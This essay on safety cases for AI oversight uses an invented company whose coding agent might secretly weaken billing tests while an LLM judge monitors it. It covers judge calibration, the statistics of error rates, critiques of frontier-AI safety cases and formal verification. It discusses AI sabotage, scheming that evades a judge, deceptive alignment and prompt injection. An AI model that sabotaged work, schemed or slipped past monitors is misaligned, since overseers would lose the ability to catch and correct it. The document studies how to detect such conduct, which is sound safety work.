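A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and splits it into smaller claims until evidence such as a test report can support each one directly. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) recommends also stating the strategy behind each split, the context in which a claim holds, and any assumptions. Engineers often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for these elements.

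### A tree for the billing software

A small tree for the running example might look like this:

- If the coding agent sabotages the billing software, the company finds out within a day.
  - The log contains everything the agent did. Evidence: engineers ran test scripts and compared the log with the files that changed.
  - The parser and the rule checker work correctly. Evidence: machine-checked proofs.
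  - The judge recognises violations. Evidence: the security team reviewed the judge's instructions.
  - Every alert reaches the reviewer on duty. Evidence: a test of all 202 possible inputs, and a daily test alert.
  - The reviewer recognises the real violations among the alerts. Evidence: training records.

When the agent weakens the billing test, no hard rule fires, so the company finds out only if all five claims hold. The evidence for the third claim shows what the company asked the judge to look for, but not how often the judge finds it. The training records have the same weakness. The tree looks nearly finished and already contains many proofs, but adding more to the second branch would not make the top claim any more credible.

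The third claim, "The judge recognises violations", is also worded too strongly, since every judge misses some. *MASSC Issue 3*, a UK military manual on safety cases for aircraft, discusses a similar problem with the claim that all aircrew are qualified. A training unit could never support that claim, because trainees have to fly too, so the manual suggests claiming that everyone is either qualified or under instruction by someone who is. The company might instead claim that the judge flags at least 75% of violations in sessions like last month's.

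The company could support part of this claim with its calibration set, in which the judge flagged 45 of 50 violations, but it would then need branches for the assumptions behind that figure. It can easily show that the judge still uses the tested model and instructions, but it would find it much harder to show that the 50 violations resemble what a real agent would do, because it has no sample of sabotage that went undetected.

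### What the Nimrod safety case left open

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by the British lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, run into a bay in the fuselage and ignited on a hot-air pipe.

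The Nimrod's safety case should have identified this danger. It took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, which quotes the review. The review's executive summary, available as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, reports that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard, H73, was in both groups.

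BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team failed to read the reports carefully and later rated hazard H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

Other parts of the safety case were complete but false. *MASSC Issue 3* recounts that the case listed a fire detection and suppression system as protection for the area where the fire started, but that area had no such system. The case also stated that the hot-air pipe was in use only when the engines started, but crews routinely used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight. These errors were arguably worse than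 the open hazards, because a careful reader can see from an open hazard that work remains.

In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety", in which organisations produce documents stating that equipment is safe at the expense of making it safe. Almost nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrod knew its safety case existed. The organisations involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

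The billing company could easily make the same assumption about its judge after a year without a serious alert, but a judge that gave every session a score of 12 would produce the same record. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* repeats the review's observation that the space shuttle Challenger could have counted as safe the day before it was lost, if judged by past incidents alone.

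The Nimrod case is also a warning about relying on correct components. *MASSC Issue 3* considers it at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft failed. The pipe was meant to be hot, and the valve that released the fuel worked as designed. Proofs that each part met its specification would probably not have revealed the danger, which came from putting the pipe and valve close together.

The comparison has limits, because the Nimrod's problem was easier to solve than the judge's. Someone who looked into the bay could have seen that it had no fire suppression system, but the billing company can't tell by looking at its judge whether the judge recognises sabotage.

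In his speech, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" but recommends keeping them short, writing them in-house and renaming them "Risk Cases", so that their writers look for risks instead of assuming safety. He also warns that Goal Structuring Notation can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the tree starts from the conclusion that the system is safe. According to Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's equipment organisation, his review led to the creation of an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority.

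### Ways to bring the doubts into the open

Hawkins and colleagues propose splitting a safety case into two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards. A separate confidence argument contains the reasons a sceptical reader should believe those claims. They argue that mixing the two produces long, rambling documents in which weak points are easy to overlook.

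They call any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence an "assurance deficit". The writers look for such gaps at three kinds of places in the tree:

| What the writers assert | In the billing example | A possible assurance deficit |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller claims are enough to support the larger one | The five claims show that the company would notice sabotage within a day | No claim covers sabotage that the agent spreads over several sessions |
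| The context is right | The company's list of violations is the right one | The list leaves out changes to test data |
| The evidence supports the claim | 45 flags on 50 violations show that the judge is good enough | Experts invented the 50 violations, and real ones may be subtler |

For each assertion, the confidence argument has to give reasons to believe it, show that the writers have looked for gaps, and explain why the remaining gaps are acceptable.

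GovAI criticized Anthropic's monitoring reports, in effect for a deficit like the one in the first row, in the step from "the monitor flags attacks" to "a person finds out".

Listing the gaps also helps a company decide what to test next. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of code that must always return a value. If nobody has checked it for infinite loops, the safety case's writers should ask how likely such a check would be to find one. The billing company should likewise ask how likely its judge would be to fail a test on weakened billing tests. Other judges have approved plausible but faulty work, so this one could well fail, and the company should run the test before proving anything more about the parser.

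In Assurance 2.0, a method by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, part of writing the case is looking for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. One defeater for the billing case is that the judge might approve a weakened test because the agent did what the user asked. The company could test for this by planting such edits. If the judge misses them, the company has to change the judge or withdraw the claim. Doubts that nobody can resolve stay in the document as residual doubts, and someone has to consciously accept them.

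In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) also wants writers to counter confirmation bias by looking for ways a system may be unsafe. Hawkins expects improving this process to do more good than new notations or tools.

These methods would have made hazard H73 harder to overlook, but they can't remove judgment from the case. Hawkins and colleagues want writers to keep breaking down the reasons for believing an assertion until no reasonable observer would deny that the evidence counts in its favour. That standard is easy to meet, because even the review of the judge's instructions counts slightly in the assertion's favour. No rule determines when the remaining doubts are small enough. A company could also fill in its list of defeaters as carelessly as BAE Systems filled in its list of hazards.

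### Borrowing the method for frontier AI

Since 2024, several AI companies and research groups have proposed or adopted safety cases for the most capable models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that this work uses the term "safety case" but leaves out much of the method.

Their main complaint is that these cases concentrate on whether to release a finished model. They write that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because planes don't crash in tests. A safety case for an AI model should therefore also cover decisions about training data and training methods, and continue until the developer retires the model.

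Feakins and colleagues also consider the risk assessments behind these cases too thin. One influential framework covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the damage is that large, and who decides. In another published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why that evidence is enough. The judge's branch in the billing tree also lacks such an argument.

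The criticism of the focus on release is convincing for many risks. If a developer removes information about weapons from the training data, for example, later safeguards may have less to catch. The criticism is less helpful for the judge. Engineers understand fairly well which design decisions help an engine survive a bird strike, but nobody knows which training decisions would guarantee that a language model recognises a weakened test. A company therefore has to rely mostly on measuring what the judge does.

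The paper's examples depend on such measurements. To illustrate risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite a finding by OpenAI and Apollo Research that training a model to reason about written safety rules cut its rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer could accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But the researchers know the remaining rate only if they can recognise scheming as well after the training as before it.

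In an extreme, made-up case, a model schemes in 12% of tests and the judge catches 90% of those cases, so the measured rate is 10.8%. After training, the model schemes in 9% of tests, but more subtly, and the judge catches only 10% of those cases. The measured rate is then 0.9%, a fall of more than 90%, while the true rate has fallen by only a quarter. There is no sign that this happened in the OpenAI and Apollo study, but a safety case that cites such a result should include evidence about the judge's sensitivity after the training.

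Feakins and colleagues also draw an example tree for two dangers: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals, and help with weapons of mass destruction. The tree's evidence comes from published research, including Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model scores another's behaviour. This is reasonable for an illustration, but in a real case the developer would have to add a branch on the scoring model's accuracy.

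Some of the researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise had already considered stages before release. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute discuss steps during development, though too briefly in the critics' view. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, who wrote the framework with the damage threshold, mention that developers could adapt it to decisions about continuing to train a model. OpenAI's September 2026 work on safety cases concerns training, so at least one developer now considers more than release.

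Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues, according to Feakins and colleagues, that the safety case format has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Safety cases should work that way, but the Nimrod's safety case supports Greenblatt's worry, because its writers began with the conclusion that the aircraft was safe.

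The traditional method also has less evidence behind it than its long history might suggest. *Safety Cases*, which Habli co-wrote, asks how far safety cases meet the needs of the people who rely on them, and what research could answer that question. So AI developers can't assume that a safety case will make their systems safer just because it follows the older rules closely.

### Where newer proposals leave the judge

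*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) sketches a safety case that includes a claim about the monitor's ability to flag dangerous reasoning. It treats detailed support for that claim as out of scope and refers readers to existing work.

Automating the safety case doesn't solve the problem either. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes storing each safety claim as a machine-readable record with a score, the method of measurement and a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model. Software then combines the records according to set rules and blocks a release if, for instance, the score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) is not above 0.95.

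Such a system would prevent some mistakes, such as releasing a different model from the one that passed the tests. But, as with Koomullil's certificates, the result is only as reliable as the scores, and someone or something still has to decide which of the model's replies were harmful.

The rules for combining scores also need checking. Zhao suggests that when a developer combines two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 into one voting system, a conservative rule might give the system the lower score, 0.6. Suppose each score is the share of attacks that the model withstands. The share that both models withstand could then be as low as 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. If the system fails whenever either model fails, that share is its true score, so the rule could overstate the system's robustness.

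### Evidence that supports the wrong claim

A company might try to support the judge's branch with evidence about something related, such as research showing that the agent's written reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects the computation behind its answers. Li and colleagues argue that such research doesn't show that a monitor can use the reasoning to detect problems, and that a monitor's success doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful.

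In Li and colleagues' first study, a DeepSeek model looked for security vulnerabilities in code. The researchers identified a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with spotting a vulnerability, and removed it. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning step is connected to the answer.

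A jury of three language models nevertheless judged the reasoning badly. It matched the human labels in 42% of cases, while always giving the most common label would have matched 53%. Across three reasoning models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. With stricter instructions, it rejected almost everything. The task was difficult but feasible, since an independent expert with the same information agreed moderately well with the original human labels (κ = 0.56, compared with about 0.15 for the jury).

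The second study had the opposite result. Models answered factual questions, some with a hint that appealed to an authority. A monitor correctly identified the cases in which the hint had changed the answer, but seven analyses failed to find a compact mechanism inside the model that explained the change. A simple rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the written reasoning may not have helped the monitor.

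So for the billing company, neither faithful reasoning nor a good result on easy cases can replace a direct test of whether the judge recognises weakened tests.

### When several pieces of evidence share one error

A safety case often cites several pieces of evidence for an important claim. Together, they provide less support if the same mistake could have produced all of them.

In one case from the first study, the DeepSeek model claimed that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in the programming language C, could cause a program to reserve too little memory. All three jurors accepted this analysis, but it was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. A safety case might present the verdicts as three independent approvals, even though the jurors were all OpenAI models working from the same instructions.

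Treating results that share a source as independent can make a regulator overconfident. Suppose a regulator initially thinks the billing company's judge is as likely to be good enough as not. The company presents three favourable results, each three times as likely if the judge is good enough. The tree would list them as three pieces of evidence whether or not they were independent. If they are independent, the odds that the judge is good enough rise to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96%. If they share a source and would always have come out the same way, the odds rise only to 3 to 1, or 75%.

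Shared errors are especially dangerous when the evidence is hard to check. A regulator who doubts the exhaustive test of stage five can rerun all 202 inputs in a moment, but checking the experts' labels requires other experts, who may have the same blind spots. The company may also have used one language model to invent the violations, suggest the labels and judge the results. If that model doesn't classify weakened tests as violations, all three steps could share that error, and the measured sensitivity would still be high.

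Organisations can share errors in the same way. The ministry's team and an independent adviser both approved the Nimrod's safety case, but they relied on the manufacturer's work without checking it properly.

The confidence argument would be a good place to deal with this. In it, the billing company could record which model, people and transcripts each piece of evidence about the judge came from. A regulator could then see when three favourable results all depend on the same model, and ask for at least one test that doesn't use it.

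## Why does assurance effort go to the stages that are easy to specify?

The billing company's safety case has proofs for the parser but only a review of the judge's instructions. That company is invented, and real companies rarely publish how they divide testing among the stages of an oversight pipeline. The nearest public evidence comes from open-source AI agents, which also combine ordinary code with decisions by a language model.

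### What agent developers test

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 agent projects with at least 100 stars, a mark of popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub, and recorded which kinds of test each contained. The categories overlap.

| Kind of test | Projects |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests of the code | 137 (87.3%) |
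| Tests of security or safety boundaries | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks and simulated attacks | 78 (49.7%) |
| Prompt injection and similar attacks | 8 (5.1%) |

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping that an agent will follow them. Only eight projects test for this or something similar, and at least one does so partly by testing ordinary code, which doesn't require a model to make any decisions. Those tests check that a fixed header comes first in each prompt and that the program rejects file paths containing line breaks.

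These figures show which tests exist, but not how much work went into them. A project with one benchmark script counts the same as a project with a thousand test cases. Half of the projects evaluate the model's behaviour in some way, and developers may keep further evaluations private.

In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the code in ten widely used agents was run by the agents' tests. They singled out code whose behaviour depends on a model's output, such as code that reads a model's reply and starts the tool it names. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines in this code and 49% of the lines in the whole project. They also ran 41% of the branches (the alternative paths at each decision in a program) in this code and 37% in the whole project. So there is little sign that developers neglect this code in particular.

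The code that Xiong and colleagues picked out is still ordinary code, though, and corresponds to stage five of the billing pipeline, which handles the judge's score, not to the judge. The study is more useful as a warning about the deterministic stages. When the researchers planted small faults in this code, the existing tests caught only 34% of them on average. Their tool for writing better tests found 122 bugs in the agents, and developers have confirmed 69 of them.

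All of this is indirect evidence about oversight. The developer of a coding agent mostly wants it to finish tasks, whereas a company that builds a monitor has an obvious reason to measure how well it judges, as Anthropic did. There is decent evidence that agent developers test code more often than model behaviour, but saying the same of oversight teams would be a guess.

### Possible reasons for the skew

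The simplest explanation is that nobody can write a specification for good judgment. Xiong and colleagues found a similar pattern within ordinary code. Tests generally covered decisions better when the model's output had a fixed format or few possible values, as in rules about which tools an agent may use. Coverage was worse when the possible values were open-ended, as in code that coordinates several agents, apparently because developers test the cases they can list.

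But only a proof needs a full specification. An engineer can run a test knowing just the right answer for the case at hand. For example, nobody has a general rule for spotting weakened tests, but an accountant can work out the correct billing total and see that the agent's version is wrong.

For many prompt injections, the correct behavior is even easier to specify. If a web page tells the agent to email a password to a stranger, the agent passes if it doesn't send the password. Many developers in Dai and colleagues' sample care about security, since 95 projects test security or safety boundaries. But very few test for attacks like this, and a missing specification can't explain why.

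The lack of a cheap source of right answers can't explain it either, though that lack probably matters for subtler violations. For a compression program, the right answer is the original file, which decompression should restore. For a judge, right answers have to come from paid experts, who may disagree, as the researchers in *TASTE* often did.

A better explanation for the missing prompt injection tests is that a model's behaviour varies from run to run, while the usual testing tools expect one fixed result. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that PyTest and Unittest, two standard Python testing tools, have no built-in way to check outputs that vary or the sequence of steps an agent took. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes using repeated runs and statistics to check whether a change to a prompt or model has made an agent worse, because ordinary tests assume a fixed output and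 a verdict of pass or fail.

Engineers need many cases to detect a decline in the judge's performance. Suppose a change to the judge's instructions lowers its sensitivity from 80% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, engineers need about 290 violations for each version, or fewer if both versions judge the same ones. The company's calibration set has 50. By contrast, when a programmer breaks stage five, one run of a good test always reveals it.

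Developers can get repeatable test results by replacing the model with a stand-in that gives prepared answers, as *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes. In the billing pipeline, the stand-in would return a score of 85, and the test would check that an alert goes out. This is a good test of stage five, but it would pass even if the real judge gave every weakened test a 12. A company that counts passing tests could have hundreds without ever having tested the judge.

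The need to retest a judge after every change is a weaker explanation than it seems, because engineers also have to repair a proof when the code changes. They can often reuse a judge's labels, since a new judge can score the same 200 labeled transcripts within minutes. The labels become outdated when the agent starts misbehaving in new ways, or when engineers have adjusted the judge to fit those transcripts so often that the test no longer includes unfamiliar cases.

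Marketing is another possible reason. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) suggests that once AI makes programs very quick to write, the remaining business gains will come from ensuring they are correct. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports a sharp rise in the number of verification start-ups and warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified". AWS already advertises "provable assurance" for a product whose translation step has no proof. Companies evidently believe that such terms attract customers. That doesn't show that marketing leads them to test their judges less, and a company could equally advertise a judge's measured error rate.

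Different teams may also own the code and the judge, so that the engineers who know how to test thoroughly never work on the judge. Carlucci and colleagues found no owner in the public record for the policies that access controls enforce, so unclear ownership does occur in oversight. But that example concerns the deterministic rules, and it doesn't show that the problem is worse for judges. This explanation has the least evidence of those considered here.

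### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, most companies couldn't afford to spend much on proofs. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked on the project with Theorem, a formal verification company.

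*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project avoided writing specifications. Many open-source libraries come with small test programs for fuzzing, which runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. For each of 239 such programs, the project used software to compile the library and the test program together and generate a theorem stating that the result never crashes. Claude then wrote a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and a program called Rocq checked it. When Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library and proved the theorem for the repaired version. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs.

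The theorem covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes. For each of them, the test program ends normally, without misusing memory or failing any of its built-in checks. The trusted base has three parts:

- The test program and the theorem have to express what people mean by correct.
- The mathematical description of the processor and of Linux has to match the real ones. It covers RISC-V, an open processor design, and programs that do one thing at a time.
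- Rocq has to be sound, along with the compiler, operating system and hardware it runs on.

Because the proof is about the compiled program, it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. But most servers use other processors, so they run a differently compiled version and their owners still have to trust a compiler. This limit may not last long. Later in October, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux program compiled for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers.

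The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years overstates the progress somewhat, because the seL4 developers proved that their code does what a detailed specification requires, whereas most of Claude's theorems establish only that a test program doesn't crash. The billing company's parser could return an empty record for every log line without crashing. Some of the test programs check more, such as whether compressing and decompressing a file restores it, and the proofs then cover that too.

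Lim and colleagues object that each test program uses its library in only one way. Their example is an invented library that hands out stored data in pieces. Suppose it holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. Only 24 bytes remain after the first request, but the library checks the second request against the original 64, allows it, and reads 16 bytes past the end of the data. A test program that asks for data only once can't trigger this bug, so Claude could prove that the program doesn't crash on any input while the bug remained in the library.

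Their remedy is a test program that tries every permitted order of requests, and they have published such programs for 29 libraries. They leave the proofs to others as open challenges, because proofs about arbitrarily long sequences of requests are harder. To write these programs, AI agents first extract the rules for using a library from its code and documentation. An LLM judge helps the agents refine some of these rules before people check the finished programs. So part of the proof's trusted base comes from a judgment stage.

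Anthropic's project has another judgment stage. Claude could make a theorem easy to prove by changing a library so that it does nothing and therefore can't crash. To discourage this, the project penalised changes to the libraries, logged them and had them audited. An auditor has to decide whether a change repaired the library or removed its functionality, which is much like deciding whether the coding agent corrected the billing test or weakened it.

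### What labels cost

Labeling transcripts to check a judge has always taken far less work than a traditional proof. Suppose an expert needs half an hour to assess a one-hour session, and two experts assess each of the 200 transcripts in the billing company's calibration set. That takes 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work for one person. The seL4 proof took roughly 180 times as much work. So the effort of labeling can't be the main reason for having no calibration set at all.

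The test takes far more work if the company wants naturally occurring violations. In the earlier example, 10 of 100,000 daily actions were violations, so someone reading actions at random would have to read about 500,000 to find 50. At a minute each, that is more than four years of full-time work. The company can plant violations instead, which takes far less work, but then it has to argue that the planted ones resemble real ones.

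AI has reduced the effort of writing proofs much more than the effort of producing trustworthy labels. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models well because a proof checker rejects nonsense and the model tries again. A language model can also label transcripts, but nothing automatically rejects its wrong labels.

The difference already shows in ordinary engineering work. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked a model to write a formal description of the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company specialises in verification, think this is an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. Two short prompts could produce a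 thousand labelled transcripts as quickly, but experts would still have to check the labels.

Faster proofs could widen the gap between the deterministic stages and the judge. A manager who compares an afternoon of proofs with five weeks of expert labelling will be tempted to order more proofs, especially if the word "verified" appeals to customers. But faster proofs could also narrow the gap by finishing the deterministic stages early and freeing engineers to work on the judge. Tolmach and Klaus, like Lim and colleagues, think the difficult part of verification is now deciding what to prove. If companies hire people for that, the new staff will be good at defining acceptable behaviour, a skill also needed to write the judge's guidelines.

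### Can proofs cover AI behaviour?

Some researchers would defend the skew on the grounds that proof will eventually extend to the behaviour of AI systems. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that provable safety is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Guaranteed Safe AI, a related framework by Dalrymple and colleagues, has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification.

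In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson compares Guaranteed Safe AI with the models that structural engineers use to make useful estimates of what forces a bridge can withstand. Dickson argues that Guaranteed Safe AI goes far beyond such estimates by promising formal guarantees about a world that nobody can describe completely. A proof applies to the model, so the guarantee may not hold in reality if the model leaves something out.

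Even if researchers prove something about a simplified version of a large neural network, the full network can behave in ways that the simplified one doesn't.

Bridges built with approximate models usually stand for a long time, so supporters of formal guarantees can reasonably reply that a proof relying on the same models should be at least as useful. Anyone can also check a proof that a design follows the accepted rules, so a regulator doesn't have to rely on an expert who may be incompetent or corrupt.

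The reply works for bridges because engineers have learned from long experience which design rules keep bridges standing. The billing company's list of approved hosts puts it in a similar position. A regulator could check a proof that stage three flags every connection to a host not on the list, without trusting the company's engineers. No comparable rule exists for weakened tests. In Guaranteed Safe AI, such a rule would belong in the safety specification, so the framework needs an answer to the question that the company now leaves to its judge.

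Supporters can avoid the difficulty with neural networks by proving things about an AI's output. Anthropic's project did this, and it didn't need to prove anything about Claude because Rocq would have rejected a false proof whatever Claude intended. The project is strong evidence that the approach works for software, where compiled code and a description of the processor make up most of the world model. It is much weaker evidence that the approach would work for an agent that negotiates contracts or gives medical advice.

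The UK research agency ARIA is funding work on both kinds of problem. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes a future in which AI works safely in areas where people now must oversee every step. One part of the programme develops the theory, and another applies today's methods to important practical problems. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* has a narrower aim. It recommends formal methods for protecting banking, energy and messaging systems from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and explicitly doesn't claim that they solve AI safety in general. Dickson's objections have much less force against this proposal.

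### The case for starting with the provable part

Even if the judge is never formally verified, there are good reasons to verify the code first. Anthropic warns that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs, including those in the parser. A proof that the parser is correct would cover even inputs chosen by a hostile agent.

Faulty code also spoils measurements of the judge. If the parser drops the names of edited files, the judge will miss weakened tests, and the company may spend weeks rewriting the judge's instructions. Once someone fixes the parser, the company has to measure the judge again, so getting the code right first saves work. Xiong and colleagues found untested branches and missed faults, which suggests that many developers still have a lot of this work to do.

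A company risks never getting past the stages that are easy to specify, because there is always another property to prove, as Lim and colleagues show with libraries that already have a proof. Each new proof is a visible achievement, even if it barely raises the catch rate, while the first honest measurement of a judge may be embarrassing.

Focusing on the stages that are easy to specify is reasonable while proofs take little effort and the code still has bugs that an agent could exploit, but it becomes a mistake when it delays the first measurement of the judge. Experts can start labelling transcripts before the company finishes its proofs, because they can read the raw logs. Any company that can pay for a round-the-clock reviewer can also afford five weeks of the experts' time.

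## How can a judgment stage be tested, and how far can the test be trusted?

The billing company can test its LLM judge by running it on cases with known answers and counting the errors. The arithmetic is simple, but getting the right cases and knowing how far the result applies beyond the test are harder.

### A test in five steps

1. Define a violation. The experts need a written rule that two of them would apply in the same way, such as "an edit to a test is a violation if the old expected value was right".

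2. Draw the cases. The calibration set should be a random sample of the sessions that the judge will meet. It is tempting to pick difficult sessions, because they reveal the most errors. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims in chatbots' answers. For one kind of prompt, 67% of its flags were right in a sample of mostly difficult answers, but 96% were right in a balanced sample. Random sessions contain few violations, though, so the company also has to plant some. It can then estimate specificity from the random sessions and sensitivity mainly from the planted ones.

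3. Label the cases independently. Two experts label each session without seeing the judge's score or each other's labels, then discuss their disagreements.

4. Estimate both error rates. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, and tuning the judge only on other data. The company needs both rates, because the model judges in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) agreed with people on about 94% of test items but found at most 20% of the rare faulty ones.

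5. Repeat the test after every change. For Crayton, a new judge, new wording, a different mix of models or a different way of sampling each creates a new validation problem.

The company should also check that the judge's verdicts have an effect. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The LLM judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 test conversations. But the code that decided whether a conversation had failed didn't use the judge's output, and it passed all 220.

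### From the flag rate to the true rate

Suppose the judge flags 3% of the company's sessions. This isn't the share of sessions with violations, because the judge misses some violations and flags some acceptable sessions. If θ is the true share, the flags come from two sources:

flag rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

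Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the true rate is 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%. With a specificity of 0.97, the rate is zero, because false alarms alone would explain every flag. With 0.96, the formula gives an impossible −1.3%.

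Sensitivity matters much less here. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 only lowers the estimate from 1.3% to 1.1%. So when violations are rare, the company has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely before it can estimate how often its agent misbehaves.

Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval, based on this variance:

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

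Here p is the flag rate among n judged sessions, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity. The calibration set contains m₀ acceptable sessions and m₁ violations. The three bracketed terms are the uncertainty from the flag rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. The full method also makes small adjustments, such as adding one success and one failure to each calibration count, to make the interval more reliable for small samples.

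If a judge flags 300 of 10,000 sessions, and in the calibration set it passes 147 of 150 acceptable sessions and flags 40 of 50 violations, the 95% interval for the true violation rate runs from 0% to about 3.7%, or from none to about 370 of the 10,000 sessions. About 98% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, the share of acceptable sessions the judge passes, so having the judge read more sessions would barely narrow the interval. Labelling 1,500 acceptable sessions instead of 150 would narrow it to between 0.2% and 2.3%, if the judge passed the same share.

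In one of their examples, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labels to get an interval shorter than ten percentage points. The example is favourable because the corrected rate is zero and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. A width of ten points may be good enough for comparing two chatbots, but it is far too wide for measuring violations that occur in 1% of sessions.

### How little a small sample proves

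The judge's own error rates are just as uncertain. If it flags 40 of 50 violations, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 67% to 89%, so as far as the company can tell, the judge could be missing anywhere from one violation in nine to one in three.

Showing that a judge almost never misses takes many more cases. A judge that misses 1% of violations would flag n of them in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. The judge therefore has to catch about 300 labelled violations without a miss for the company to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. If the judge misses one, the company needs about 470 in total. The violations must also be independent. If an engineer makes 300 of them by changing the numbers in one weakened test, they are closer to one case than to 300. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) observes that researchers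 typically don't justify the size of their validation samples.

A small calibration set can make a safety claim impossible to support. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, while keeping the chance of wrongly certifying an unsafe model below 5%. Suppose the billing company sets the limit at 2% of sessions. If the model failed at exactly that rate, the judge would flag 3.56% of sessions (0.80 × 2% + 0.02 × 98%).

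If the company knew the judge's error rates exactly, any flag rate below about 3.3% on 10,000 sessions would pass, including the observed 3%. When the error rates are estimated from 50 violations and 150 acceptable sessions, Feng and colleagues' formula requires a flag rate below 1.7%. The judge would exceed that limit even if the agent never misbehaved, because it mistakenly flags 2% of acceptable sessions. They call the difference between these two situations the "oracle gap".

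### What has to stay the same

Lee and colleagues' correction works if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new sessions as on the calibration set. The share of violations may differ, so a quarter of the company's calibration set can be violations even if only 1% of real sessions are.

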